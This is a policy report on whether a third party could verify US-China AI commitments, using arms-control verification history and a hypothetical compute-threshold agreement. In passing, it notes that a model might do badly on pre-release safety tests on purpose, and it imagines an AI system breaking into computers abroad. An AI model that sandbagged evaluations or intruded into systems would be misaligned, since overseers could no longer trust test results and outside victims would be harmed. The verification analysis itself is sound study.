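# Could a third party police AI guardrails between the United States and China? Monitoring and verification on the arms control model

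## What have the United States and China agreed on AI, and what would verifying it mean?

The United States and China have the two most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) industries, and in 2026 their leaders began to make small commitments to each other about the technology. The two governments agreed to hold talks on its risks and to warn each other of serious AI incidents. By the American account, they also agreed that a human should take part in any major military decision. Neither government has announced a way to check that the other is keeping these commitments.

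Arms control is the obvious model for third-party monitoring of AI guardrails between the United States and China. States that agree to limit missiles or chemical weapons have often also agreed on what each must report, who may inspect and what the inspectors may see, and some treaties assign the checking to an international body. Whether the same could work for AI depends partly on technology and politics, but first on whether the two countries have agreed to anything that can be checked, and so far they have agreed to very little.

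### The record, from Geneva to Shenzhen

Formal talks between the two governments on AI began with a meeting in Geneva on 14 May 2024. It produced no joint statement or common project, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. US officials raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and Chinese officials objected to US export controls on AI chips. That November, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel lapsed when the US administration changed. In the run-up to the Washington summit of September 2026, the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* still called the Lima statement the only concrete AI understanding between the two countries.

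During Donald Trump's summit in Beijing in May 2026, his Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the two countries would set up a "protocol" of best practices to keep non-state actors, such as criminals or terrorists, from obtaining the most powerful models. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that Bessent thought Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails because the United States was ahead. Trump sounded less sure. He told Fox News that guardrails were hard to propose "when we are competing with each other", though he wanted to have some.

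On 19 May a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman confirmed that the leaders had agreed on a dialogue between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House had not formally announced the dialogue by then. The word "protocol" does not appear in the AI passages the two governments published in September.

Expectations for the first round of talks were modest. Paul Triolo, a partner at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge, expected the negotiators to try to settle basic terms, such as the definition of a "frontier" (most advanced) AI model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that the two teams discussed AI in September during their trade consultations.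 On 24 September, with Xi in Washington, Trump said he expected no move towards guardrails and wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

The Washington summit produced parallel statements from the two governments. Late on 25 September the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) gives both governments' wording. The Chinese version is the seventh item in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The substance is the same, except that the Chinese ministry wrote "AI" throughout and put the next exchange "in" November, where the White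 House wrote "by" November. Neither passage defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that outsiders could not tell which incidents would justify using the channel, or what notice each side had to give the other.

A few hours before the White House published its fact sheet, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the leaders had finished without a formal AI agreement. Two unilateral statements do not obviously amount to a formal agreement. The Associated Press also saw no major breakthrough, though a Beijing analyst quoted in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) read the emphasis on crisis management as an effort to make stability between the two countries more durable. A week later, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety,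 according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

In a New York speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in control of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary did not list those topics. A week after the speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported no public information on who would staff the incident channel or what either side should do after an alert. It also relayed Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one government might mistake a technical accident for an attack.

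Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the two sides' accounts differ on the main point. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to stay under human control, but it does not mention military decisions. Bessent gave the American account to CNBC the next day, saying the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He also gave a narrower version in the same interview, which Reuters reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026): "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The narrower version probably would not cover a single drone choosing a single target, as the first would. By 28 November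 neither side had explained how the understanding would work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

The US Commerce Department still tightened China's access to advanced AI chips in the week of the Shenzhen meeting, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. The presidents are due to meet a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit of large economies in Miami. Reuters listed only trade issues as unfinished business for that meeting: tariff cuts on about $30 billion of imports from each side, and the future of a tariff truce.

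The written record therefore consists of two short September passages and a sentence in a Chinese summary of the Shenzhen meeting. The only source for the protocol on non-state actors, the testing agenda and the military understanding is Bessent's remarks. Because the two governments issued separate statements, they may also interpret the same terms differently. Liu, in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared their summaries of the May summit and concluded that they meant different things by the stability both claimed. None of the published AI wording provides for an inspection, an exchange of data or any other check.

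### What a checkable agreement would contain

A guardrail is a limit or duty that a government accepts on the development or use of AI. The incident channel is a weak guardrail because each government has a duty to warn but decides for itself when that duty applies. A guardrail that outsiders could test needs more definite terms, preferably including a number. Under a hypothetical deal, which this report calls the example agreement, the United States and China would declare every training run above 10^27 operations in advance and open it to monitoring.

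An AI model is a very large collection of numbers. A training run is the computation that uses data to adjust those numbers repeatedly until the model performs well, and for the largest models it can take months. Inference is running the finished model to produce answers or actions. Both use AI chips, processors that do enormous amounts of simple arithmetic in parallel, which companies install by the tens of thousands in data centres. Compute means computing power, which can be counted in arithmetic operations, as in the example agreement, or in chips running for a given time.

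Nvidia's H200, which Bessent described in November as the most advanced chip that China could buy under licence, performs at most about 10^15 operations a second in a form of arithmetic common in training. A large run might achieve 40 percent of that, or 4 × 10^14. At this rate, 10^27 operations would take 2.5 × 10^12 seconds of chip time, which is nearly 80,000 years on one chip, about 290 days on 100,000 chips and a little under 100 days on 300,000. Training on that scale needs many chips and a lot of electricity, which at least gives an outsider something to look for.

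Under the example agreement, each government would first file declarations, which are formal statements of what it has and does. For example, it might declare that a named company will start a training run at a named site in March, using a given number of chips for a given number of days. Monitoring is collecting information about what the party is doing, whether from satellite pictures, electricity readings or visits. Verification is judging from that information whether the party is keeping the agreement. Monitoring does not guarantee verification, though people often use the two words interchangeably. A monitor could have perfect electricity readings from a data centre and still not know whether the power went into a declared training run, an undeclared one or inference.

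The two governments could do all this themselves, with each inspecting the other's sites. Or they could use a third-party monitor, meaning some other state or body that collects or judges the evidence of compliance.

### Three jobs inside the word "policing"

Talk of a third party "policing" AI guardrails combines three jobs that are separate in a criminal case: gathering evidence, judging it and carrying out the sentence. A monitor could do one of these without the others.

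Inspectors under the example agreement might visit an undeclared data centre, count 200,000 chips and establish from electricity records that the chips ran at full load for 150 days. This is evidence-gathering, and it can go wrong because of ordinary problems such as a miscount or a locked room.

Judging the evidence is harder. By the earlier arithmetic, 200,000 chips working for 150 days perform just over 10^27 operations. If they spent the whole period on one training run, the host government has broken the agreement. But the operator could reply that half the work was inference for paying customers, in which case no run reached the threshold. Somebody has to decide how much proof is enough and who must supply it.

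If one government breaches the deal, the other might stop filing its own declarations, cut off trade in chips, or abandon the deal and race to develop AI. An outside body could recommend any of these responses, but it has no means of its own to coerce either country. So the parties might accept a neutral body that counts chips while they decide for themselves whether a breach has occurred and how to respond.

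Before the September talks, Samm Sacks of the US think tank New America described a modest form of the first job, a channel through which both sides could share observations and jointly monitor AI safety incidents. ThePrint reported that she thought it would be an important starting point. The September statements provide for a channel but do not mention joint monitoring.

### Why a rival may refuse restraint that it cannot check

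Simple game theory shows the logic behind Trump's remark about guardrails between competitors. Each government can either keep the example agreement or secretly break it, and we can assign rough values to the results from one government's point of view. It gets 3 if both keep the agreement and 1 if both break it and race. If it cheats while its rival holds back, it pulls ahead and gets 4. If it holds back while the rival cheats, it gets −3.

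If the rival keeps the agreement with probability *p*, the government can expect 3*p* − 3(1 − *p*) from keeping it and 4*p* + (1 − *p*) from breaking it. Breaking it is worth more at every value of *p*, even when the government trusts its rival completely. The rival reasons the same way, so both race and each gets 1 instead of the 3 it would get if both kept the agreement.

Now add monitoring that catches a secret breach with probability *d*, early enough for both sides to return to open racing before the cheat gains anything. The cheat can now expect 4 − 3*d*, and the government that held back can expect −3 + 4*d*. Keeping the agreement becomes the better choice when

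*p* > 4(1 − *d*) / (3 − *d*).

If monitoring catches a third of breaches or fewer, no amount of trust is enough. A government has to be more than 80 percent confident in its rival if monitoring catches half of them, but only about 20 percent confident if it catches nine in ten. These thresholds rest on invented values and would move with different ones, but better monitoring would still reduce the trust that a government needs. Early detection matters a great deal, because monitoring does far less good if it reports a breach after the cheat has pulled ahead.

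Semafor reported in May that even Americans who saw some value in an AI channel with Beijing were wary of trusting China, and that others thought a dialogue could backfire. The model assumes that pulling ahead is worth more than mutual restraint. But a government that thought the race might end in disaster for the winner would score a successful breach below 3, and could then keep the agreement on trust alone if it trusted the other side enough. US officials did not describe the race that way in 2026. Trump spoke of winning it, and Bessent called America's technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

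The same reasoning helps explain why the two governments could agree without any checks. Keeping powerful models away from criminals benefits each of them whatever the other does, and a warning about an accident does the sender fairly little harm. The military understanding is different because a government that keeps the promise alone may be at a disadvantage if weapons that don't have to wait for a person can strike sooner. Each government therefore has reason to want evidence about the other's command systems before it relies on Bessent's account of a conversation in Shenzhen.

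## How did arms control treaties check compliance, and how well did it work?

The United States and the Soviet Union had the same problem with nuclear missiles. Each wanted limits on the other's arsenal, neither trusted the other to comply, and for years the Soviet government refused to admit foreign inspectors because it feared espionage. So the two governments first agreed to limits that each could check from outside the other's territory, and only later let inspectors in. Meanwhile, larger groups of states developed other ways to check compliance with limits on nuclear materials, nuclear tests and chemical weapons.

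### Satellites and a promise not to hide

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union concluded their first nuclear arms control agreements, known together as SALT I. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited missile defences, and an interim agreement capped long-range missiles. Neither provided for inspections. Each side relied on national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, sensors and signals intelligence, and the negotiators chose limits that could be checked this way. Under the interim agreement, for example, neither side could start building more fixed launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles after 1 July 1972. A fixed launcher is a large silo in the ground, so analysts could look for new ones by comparing satellite photographs of the same area over time.

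Satellites are much less useful against a government that hides things. The ABM Treaty therefore barred each side from interfering with the other's technical means or impeding them by deliberate concealment, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's summary. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) gives jamming a satellite and putting nets over mobile missiles as examples of what such promises rule out. States seem to find this kind of promise easy to make. The chief US negotiator of a much later treaty recalled it as one of the first things the two sides settled.

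A joint commission discussed ambiguous cases but could not rule on them. Under all the US-Soviet and US-Russian treaties, each government decided for itself whether the evidence showed compliance, according to UNIDIR (2019), the United Nations' disarmament research institute. The governments sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant. A photograph can show a new silo, for example, without showing what it is for. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification*, a critic's list of alleged Soviet breaches, begins with a dispute over new silos that were supposedly launch control facilities.

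This difficulty would be worse with AI, since a data centre looks the same from above whether it is training a model or running one. A ban on concealment would not help much, because data centres have roofs for ordinary reasons. Some missile treaties required the host to open a roof and display the missile to satellites, but a photograph of a rack of chips would not show what they were computing.

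### Declarations that a visit could disprove

Later treaties required each side to declare what it had and then let the other side check. The most recent was New START, which took effect in 2011 and limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, the two governments first exchanged a database of the numbers, types and locations of their missiles, launchers and bombers, including how many warheads sat on each missile, and then notified each other of changes. Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled long-range missile left the factory at Votkinsk, and report when it reached its destination. Every missile carried a unique identifier.

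Each side could then make 18 short-notice inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at sites with only non-deployed ones. At a missile base, the inspectors picked one missile and counted its re-entry vehicles, the cones that each protect a single warhead on its way down. The host could cover them to hide their design, as long as the inspectors could still count them. If the database listed three warheads for that missile and the inspectors counted four covered shapes, the declaration was false.

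Detailed declarations are useful even when a government intends to lie. Baker points out that if Russia declares a figure for every base, one visit to one base can expose a false report, whereas the United States would need to know about many sites to disprove a national total.

Before New START introduced direct counts, START I calculated warhead totals by multiplying the number of missiles of each type by a standard number of warheads. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*, this gave the United States more than 5,900 deployed warheads in July 2009, when the Pentagon put the real number below 2,200. The example agreement could have the same problem. If a monitor multiplied a company's declared chips by the hours in a year, the result would be a ceiling on how much training the company could have done. That ceiling would be far too high for a company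 that uses most of its chips for inference.

According to the Federation of American Scientists, the two sides had carried out 294 inspections and exchanged 17,516 notifications under New START by early 2019. Their combined quota for eight full years was 288 inspections, so they were using nearly every visit they were allowed.

Political disputes then stopped the inspections, which had already paused during the COVID-19 pandemic. In August 2022 Russia barred US inspectors, complaining about reciprocal access, the Arms Control Association reported. In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty over US support for Ukraine, and Russia stopped sending data and notifications. The United States responded in kind and, according to the State Department (2023), stopped facilitating Russian inspections on its territory.

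The limits continued after inspections stopped, and in the following years the State Department found no large-scale Russian activity above them. Its 2024 report did say that Russia "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number" for part of that year. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes that US officials reached this judgement from national technical means alone. That is fairly impressive for remote monitoring, but the finding is much vaguer than an on-site count of covered warheads.

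New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to keep to the central limits informally for another year, but the United States never formally replied (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). The verification methods had not failed, but they depended on each government continuing to admit the other's inspectors, and Russia stopped doing so over a war unrelated to missile counts.

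### Telling two missiles apart at a factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. It took effect in June 1988, and within three years the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles. Because the ban also covered production, each side could station up to 30 inspectors at one of the other's missile plants, day and night, for up to 13 years. The inspectors could watch the gates and patrol the fence but could not enter the plant.

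American inspectors went to Votkinsk, in the Urals, where the plant that had assembled the banned SS-20 was still assembling the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty permitted. *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter in Harahan's (1993) official history, *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, explains that the two were hard to tell apart because they had similar first stages and travelled in similar canisters on similar railcars. But the SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three, and the second stage was 2.87 metres long on the SS-20 and 3.07 metres on the SS-25.

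Inspectors measured each railcar that left the plant and was big enough to hold a banned missile. They could then X-ray it to see the dimensions of the missile inside the closed canister. Eight times a year, they could also choose a canister and have the Soviets open it. Nobody at the plant could know in advance which canisters they would choose, so hiding an SS-20 in an SS-25 canister would have risked discovery every time.

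Getting the scanner into use took almost two years. On 1 March 1990 the Soviets declared a railcar with a missile inside but refused to let the Americans scan it, because they had not yet agreed that the equipment was ready. The railcar sat in the American compound for eight days, then left unscanned, though the inspectors got its canister opened. Two more railcars left unscanned the same day. The US Secretary of State protested to the Soviet foreign minister, experts from both countries spent five days at the plant, and the scanner was working by the end of the month. Meanwhile, the Soviet inspectors in Magna, Utah, outside a plant that had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II missile, started with a tape measure and a measuring rod.

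At Soviet missile bases, inspectors instead measured the neutrons coming through the canister wall. The pattern differed between missile types because an SS-20 carried three warheads and an SS-25 only one. *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, from the same history, describes the procedure. In 1989 a US team measured both types to create a benchmark. Later teams compared each canister with it, and if the reading differed by more than 50 percent, the Soviets had to open the canister. The inspectors could also have one canister opened at random, whatever the readings. The test could therefore settle a dispute about a warhead without revealing its design.

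The United States carried out 851 inspections under the treaty over 13 years, and the Soviet Union and its successor states carried out 540, according to the State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001). The inspections ended on schedule in May 2001, though monitoring at Votkinsk continued under START I. New START later dropped that monitoring because, as its US negotiator recalled, it was expensive and not very useful.

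The one serious violation either government alleged came after the INF inspections had ended. *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation* set out the American case in 2018. By this account, Russia probably began secretly developing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, by the mid-2000s. The treaty let Russia test missiles from a fixed launcher if it meant to base them on ships or aircraft, so it first tested the 9M729 from a fixed launcher, to a range well beyond 500 kilometres. It then tested the same missile from a mobile launcher, to a range below 500 kilometres. Each test could pass as legal, but together they allowed Russia to develop a mobile missile with a banned range. Russia denied any violation.

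Baker tentatively judges that US monitoring was adequate in this case because intelligence found the missile, but that seems generous. The United States first raised the matter with Russia in 2013, several years after testing began, and by late 2018 Russia had deployed several battalions of the missile. Either the monitoring or the response was too slow to keep Russia from benefiting from the breach.

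Gate monitoring worked because a missile is large and has to leave the factory by road or rail. The output of a training run is a file of numbers, which can be sent over a network or stay where it is. AI chips leave a factory as physical objects, so a monitor at a chip plant would be a closer equivalent, but it would learn only how many chips exist, not what anyone does with them.

### Accounting for nuclear material

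Almost every state without nuclear weapons has promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) never to acquire them. Many of these states run nuclear power stations, whose fuel and waste contain uranium and plutonium. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) therefore have to audit the permitted material and establish that none has gone missing, because looking for banned material is not enough.

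The state first declares its nuclear material and the facilities that hold it, and the operators keep up-to-date records of the material. Inspectors then visit to check the records against the material itself. They count containers, weigh them, measure their radiation and send samples to a laboratory. To avoid repeating all this at every visit, they put tamper-indicating seals on containers and leave cameras running. If the seals are intact and the cameras recorded nobody touching the material, the previous count still holds.

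The agency tries to detect the loss of enough material for one bomb, which it puts at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Critics think a bomb could need much less. For the most sensitive material, the agency aims for a 90 to 95 percent chance of detection, which it can reach without measuring everything. Suppose a store holds 1,000 cans and somebody has taken a little material from 100 of them. An inspector who tests *n* cans at random will miss all the altered ones with a probability of about 0.9*ⁿ*, so testing 22 cans gives roughly a 90 percent chance of catching at least one. Testing another 22 raises the chance only to 99 percent. If the thief has instead emptied ten cans, the inspector would have to test around 200 for the same 90 percent chance, but an empty can is easy to spot. Inspectors therefore make quick, rough checks on many containers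 and sensitive measurements on a small random sample.

The agency also has to visit often enough to catch a diversion before the state could turn the material into a weapon. The interval is usually one, three or twelve months, depending on the material. Under the example agreement, 300,000 chips could finish a run at the threshold in under 100 days, so annual visits would be far too infrequent.

Random sampling would carry over to chips quite easily, since a monitor could pick serial numbers from a declared list and ask to see those chips. Seals are less promising. They work on cans of plutonium because the plutonium is supposed to stay untouched, but a working chip runs new programs all day, so a seal could show only that nobody had removed it from its rack.

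Baker reports that no state has tried to divert a bomb's worth of material from a facility under these comprehensive safeguards, which date from the early 1970s. Inspectors' first visits to North Korea also showed that the country had processed more plutonium than it had declared. But the system concentrated on declared facilities, and governments that wanted a bomb built undeclared ones. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all did so while under safeguards, without the agency noticing. An exiled opposition group exposed Iran's programme in 2002, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), another early study of what AI agreements could learn from older ones.

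Iraq was the worst failure. Before 1991 it came close to building nuclear weapons, partly in buildings next to the ones inspectors were visiting. The outside world learned how close only after a US-led coalition defeated Iraq in the Gulf War. The negotiators who designed the safeguards had expected national intelligence agencies to find and report secret plants. They also doubted that most states could build a complete weapons programme alone, and thought governments would never accept giving inspectors wider access.

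After Iraq, many governments adopted the Additional Protocol, a voluntary extra agreement that requires them to declare more of their nuclear industry, including uranium mines and factories that make centrifuges. With some qualifications, it also lets inspectors visit nearly any location in the country. Inspectors can wipe surfaces there with a cloth and have a laboratory look for particles of nuclear material that the state cannot explain. They used this power at three suspect sites in Iran and found processed uranium at all three.

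No state is known to have tried to build a secret plant for making nuclear material while under the protocol. The protocol may deter them, but as Baker says, the lack of cases also means that hardly anyone has tested it. The agency still depends on tips from intelligence services to know where to look, and it is slow to conclude that a country has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. For 2021, it was still evaluating 60 of the 132 states with both kinds of agreement.

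This part of the record is probably the most important for AI, because the example agreement would have the same weakness. Even perfect accounts from every declared data centre would not rule out an undeclared one. It would also be harder to prove a violation afterwards, because a finished training run leaves no trace comparable to uranium particles on a wall.

### Listening for a nuclear test

An underground nuclear explosion shakes the ground, which makes a test ban unusually easy to monitor from far away. The International Monitoring System has about 300 stations around the world, with sensors that detect radioactive particles and waves in the ground, sea and air. The stations send their readings to a data centre, which shares them with member states. Analysts locate the source of the waves much as they would locate an earthquake. They trace the particles by running a model of the world's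 winds backwards to see where the air came from.

The monitoring network for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 detected all six of North Korea's known tests. The organisation responsible for it budgeted roughly $100 million for verification in 2020, compared with about $150 million at the IAEA in 2022. The treaty has never entered into force, because 44 named states must ratify it first and several have not. Governments built the network anyway, since a state can host a sensor on its own territory without a treaty in force. Inspections at the site of a suspected explosion cannot begin until the treaty enters into force, and would then need the agreement of 30 of the 51 members of its executive council.

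A training run has no comparable signature. It uses a lot of electricity and gives off heat, but so does a data centre that streams films, and a seismometer on another continent would detect neither. The network still shows that monitoring can begin before a full agreement exists.

### Inspections on demand

A challenge inspection is a short-notice inspection of a suspect site at another party's request. The best-known version is in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and has 193 members. A member that suspects another of cheating can ask the executive council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to launch one. According to Wasil and colleagues, inspectors can start within 12 hours of giving notice, and the suspected state cannot refuse.

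No state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, even though Syria used chemical weapons, failed to comply with the OPCW's inspections, and lost some of its membership rights as a result. States probably hold back because a request is a public accusation against another government. The accuser may have to reveal how it knows, and if the inspectors arrive too late and find nothing, the suspect can say that they have cleared it. The IAEA's visits to suspect sites are similar in substance but have happened many times. The agency itself asks for access, so the government that supplied the tip can remain unnamed. If an AI agreement relied on Washington or Beijing to formally accuse the other, its strongest power might go unused.

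The threat of a challenge inspection may still deter some cheating, though it is hard to know how much. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development and production of biological weapons, lacks even that threat. It has no formal process for inspections or verification and relies on members to consult each other and share information voluntarily. The Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons while it was a party, and defectors revealed the program. Wasil and colleagues conclude that the lack of verification undermined the convention. They also report that the United States rejected one verification proposal because of concerns about proprietary information. AI companies could make the same objection with at least as much force.

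### What the successes had in common

The methods worked best on things that inspectors could count. A missile is several metres long, carries a serial number and does the same job from one year to the next. Inspectors can count chips too, but the example agreement limits operations, which nobody can count by looking at a chip. The two governments would also have to keep lowering this limit, which was not necessary with the limit of 1,550 warheads. As developers find more efficient methods, a run below 10^27 operations could produce a model that once needed a run above it.

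It also helped that inspectors knew where to go. Under the INF Treaty, the United States declared 31 facilities and the Soviet Union 133, and inspectors visited all of them in the first 90 days. The largest AI data centres are at least as conspicuous as a missile base. But a company can split its chips between sites or rent chips in a third country, and Iraq hid a weapons programme right next to where inspectors were working.

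Civilian use is the biggest obstacle to verifying AI limits in the way treaties verified limits on missiles and nuclear material. The SS-20 missile had no commercial use, so finding one banned missile at Votkinsk would have been enough to prove a violation. Nuclear material does have civilian uses, so its safeguards had to be more elaborate. Even so, uranium and plutonium are rare and radioactive, and obtaining them in weapons-grade form is the hardest part of making a bomb. AI chips emit nothing distinctive, and companies buy them by the hundred thousand for ordinary business, so their presence alone does not prove a violation.

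Baker is nevertheless cautiously optimistic. In each of the three nuclear categories (arms limits, non-proliferation and test bans), the strongest system in wide use has had no known major failure. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear missile bases were, which was surely more sensitive than the location of a data centre. Baker argues that AI verification would face mostly familiar difficulties if engineers first developed an affordable way to check chips without exposing their users' secrets, and governments first set up an early, incomplete monitoring system that they could strengthen later.

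The nuclear record gives this only limited support, because the strong systems have a clean record but faced very few serious attempts to cheat. Baker also doubts that there are many undiscovered nuclear programmes, partly because a government that wants a bomb for deterrence or prestige has a reason to announce it. That reasoning would not apply to a secret AI model, which could be useful for espionage or weapons design without any outsider knowing about it.

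The advice to start with a weak system has good precedents, since every strong nuclear system grew out of a weaker one. But the improvement was slow. States began to accept comprehensive safeguards in the early 1970s, and the Additional Protocol only began to address the weakness in detecting undeclared facilities in the late 1990s, after Iraq had nearly built a bomb. The example agreement may need to improve faster, because it would cover training runs that take months and its threshold could be out of date within a few years.

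## Which limits on AI could be checked from outside?

The missile treaties turned the general goal of having fewer weapons into statements that an inspector could prove false, such as a declaration that a particular missile carried three warheads. The published American and Chinese commitments on AI contain nothing that specific. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, examine how the goals of AI governance could become "concrete, checkable claims" before discussing how to verify them.

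A checkable claim must specify an object, a quantity, a place, a time and some evidence. Suppose the aim is that neither country should surprise the other with a much more powerful model. Nobody could inspect for that, but a government could promise that no company under its control will use more than 10^27 operations (the quantity) in a training run (the object), at home or on rented chips abroad (the place), unless the government has declared the run 30 days before it starts (the time). It could also promise that operators will keep records of chip use for a monitor to test (the evidence). An undeclared run of 2 × 10^27 operations would then clearly breach the promise.

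The precise promise covers less than the original aim, because a company might build a much more powerful model without a training run of that size.

### The example agreement

The example agreement adapts a case from Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026). Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, would count only computation on covered chips and would make a run above the threshold illegal unless the government has declared it and a monitor is watching it. Daley does not give a number for the threshold. The 10^27 operations used here is illustrative, and neither government has proposed it. It is a hundred times the threshold in the European Union's AI Act and ten times the main one in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump revoked.

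In Daley's design, national laws would require AI laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A jointly governed technical secretariat would receive narrowly specified reports of chip use and compare them with chip inventories and other evidence. If the reports did not match the evidence, the secretariat could ask for access to the site. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences would be.

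The agreement does not limit how large a run can be. Daley calls this kind of warning a weaker bargain than a cap, but it lets both countries continue developing AI and makes surprise less damaging. It works only if neither side expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly. A government that was ahead and expected this would have little reason to warn its rival.

### Putting six commitments to the test

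In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from Oxford University's AI governance initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues rated whether states could verify several kinds of agreement. For rules on what data centres compute, their answer is "No" today and "Yes" after five years of serious effort. For rules on AI-enabled weapons, the answer improves only from "Very limited" to "Limited".

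These ratings are expert judgements, but they rest on deliberately pessimistic assumptions that developers can spread training over many sites with little loss, that algorithms may improve rapidly, and that treaties may have to cover secret military uses. The "Yes" for data centres depends on building and installing special verification hardware and setting up a data centre that both sides have checked and trust. It therefore describes what a large programme could achieve by about the early 2030s if it were funded.

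The promise to keep humans involved in major military decisions is one of the harder limits to check from outside. A monitor would first need definitions of "major" and "involved". It would then need records from inside a command system showing that a person approved an operation before it began. Such records are among the most secret a military holds, and the military could forge them. Even genuine records might not show whether an officer thought about the decision or accepted a machine's recommendation within seconds. Whether a drone waits for a person's approval may depend on a software setting, which its owner could change after the inspectors leave.

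*Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) recommended an official dialogue on military AI that would build on the 2024 understanding about nuclear weapons. The dialogue could at least settle the definitions. A promise limited to nuclear weapons would cover fewer systems, but those systems would be just as hard for outsiders to inspect.

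An incident alert is easy to check once somebody has sent it, because both sides have the message and the time it arrived. A missing alert is much harder to interpret, because it could mean that nothing happened or that a government hid an accident. A monitor could tell the difference only if it had its own way of detecting incidents. Harack and colleagues rate detecting and responding to computational emergencies as unverifiable today and "Maybe" verifiable after five years. Some incidents would become known anyway, for example if an AI system broke into computers in another country and the victims noticed, but one that stayed inside a laboratory might never be discovered. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, includes joint consultation and review after an incident. That review could establish whether an alert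 was prompt and accurate, but it would not find incidents that nobody reported.

To check that powerful models are kept away from criminals and terrorists, a monitor would have to inspect the laboratory's security. Nuclear inspectors can detect stolen plutonium by weighing what remains, but a thief can copy a model and leave the original unchanged. A thorough security inspection would also produce a list of weaknesses that the other government would want. One part of the commitment would be simple to monitor. If both governments promised to stop companies publishing the weights of models above some level (the numbers that make up a model, which anyone could then download and run), a breach would be public. Defining the level would still be difficult, and the promise would be a burden on Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, which publish the weights of some of their best models.

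The two governments could agree on a list of tests to run before a model's release, and the release date would be public. According to Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, the monitor would need to know that the company tested the same model it released, that neither side could steal secrets during the test, and that the test measured something important. They think secure areas on AI chips could help with the first two, though existing chips may not withstand a determined government. They are less hopeful about the tests themselves, because the science of evaluating models was still at an early stage. A model might also do badly on the tests on purpose. A government that used a model only inside its own agencies could truthfully say that the model had not been released.

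Checking a cap on training compute requires the same evidence as checking the example agreement, because in both cases the monitor is looking for large undeclared runs. Governments have more reason to cheat under a cap, because they must either hide a run that exceeds it or give the run up, whereas under the example agreement they can declare it.

A pause would be a cap set low enough to stop the development of more powerful models. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose something close to this, with the United States and China leading a group of states that limits the size of training runs and restricts dangerous AI research. The limit on training runs would be about as verifiable as any other cap, but the research restrictions would be much harder to verify because research can consist of a few people with a whiteboard and some small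 experiments.

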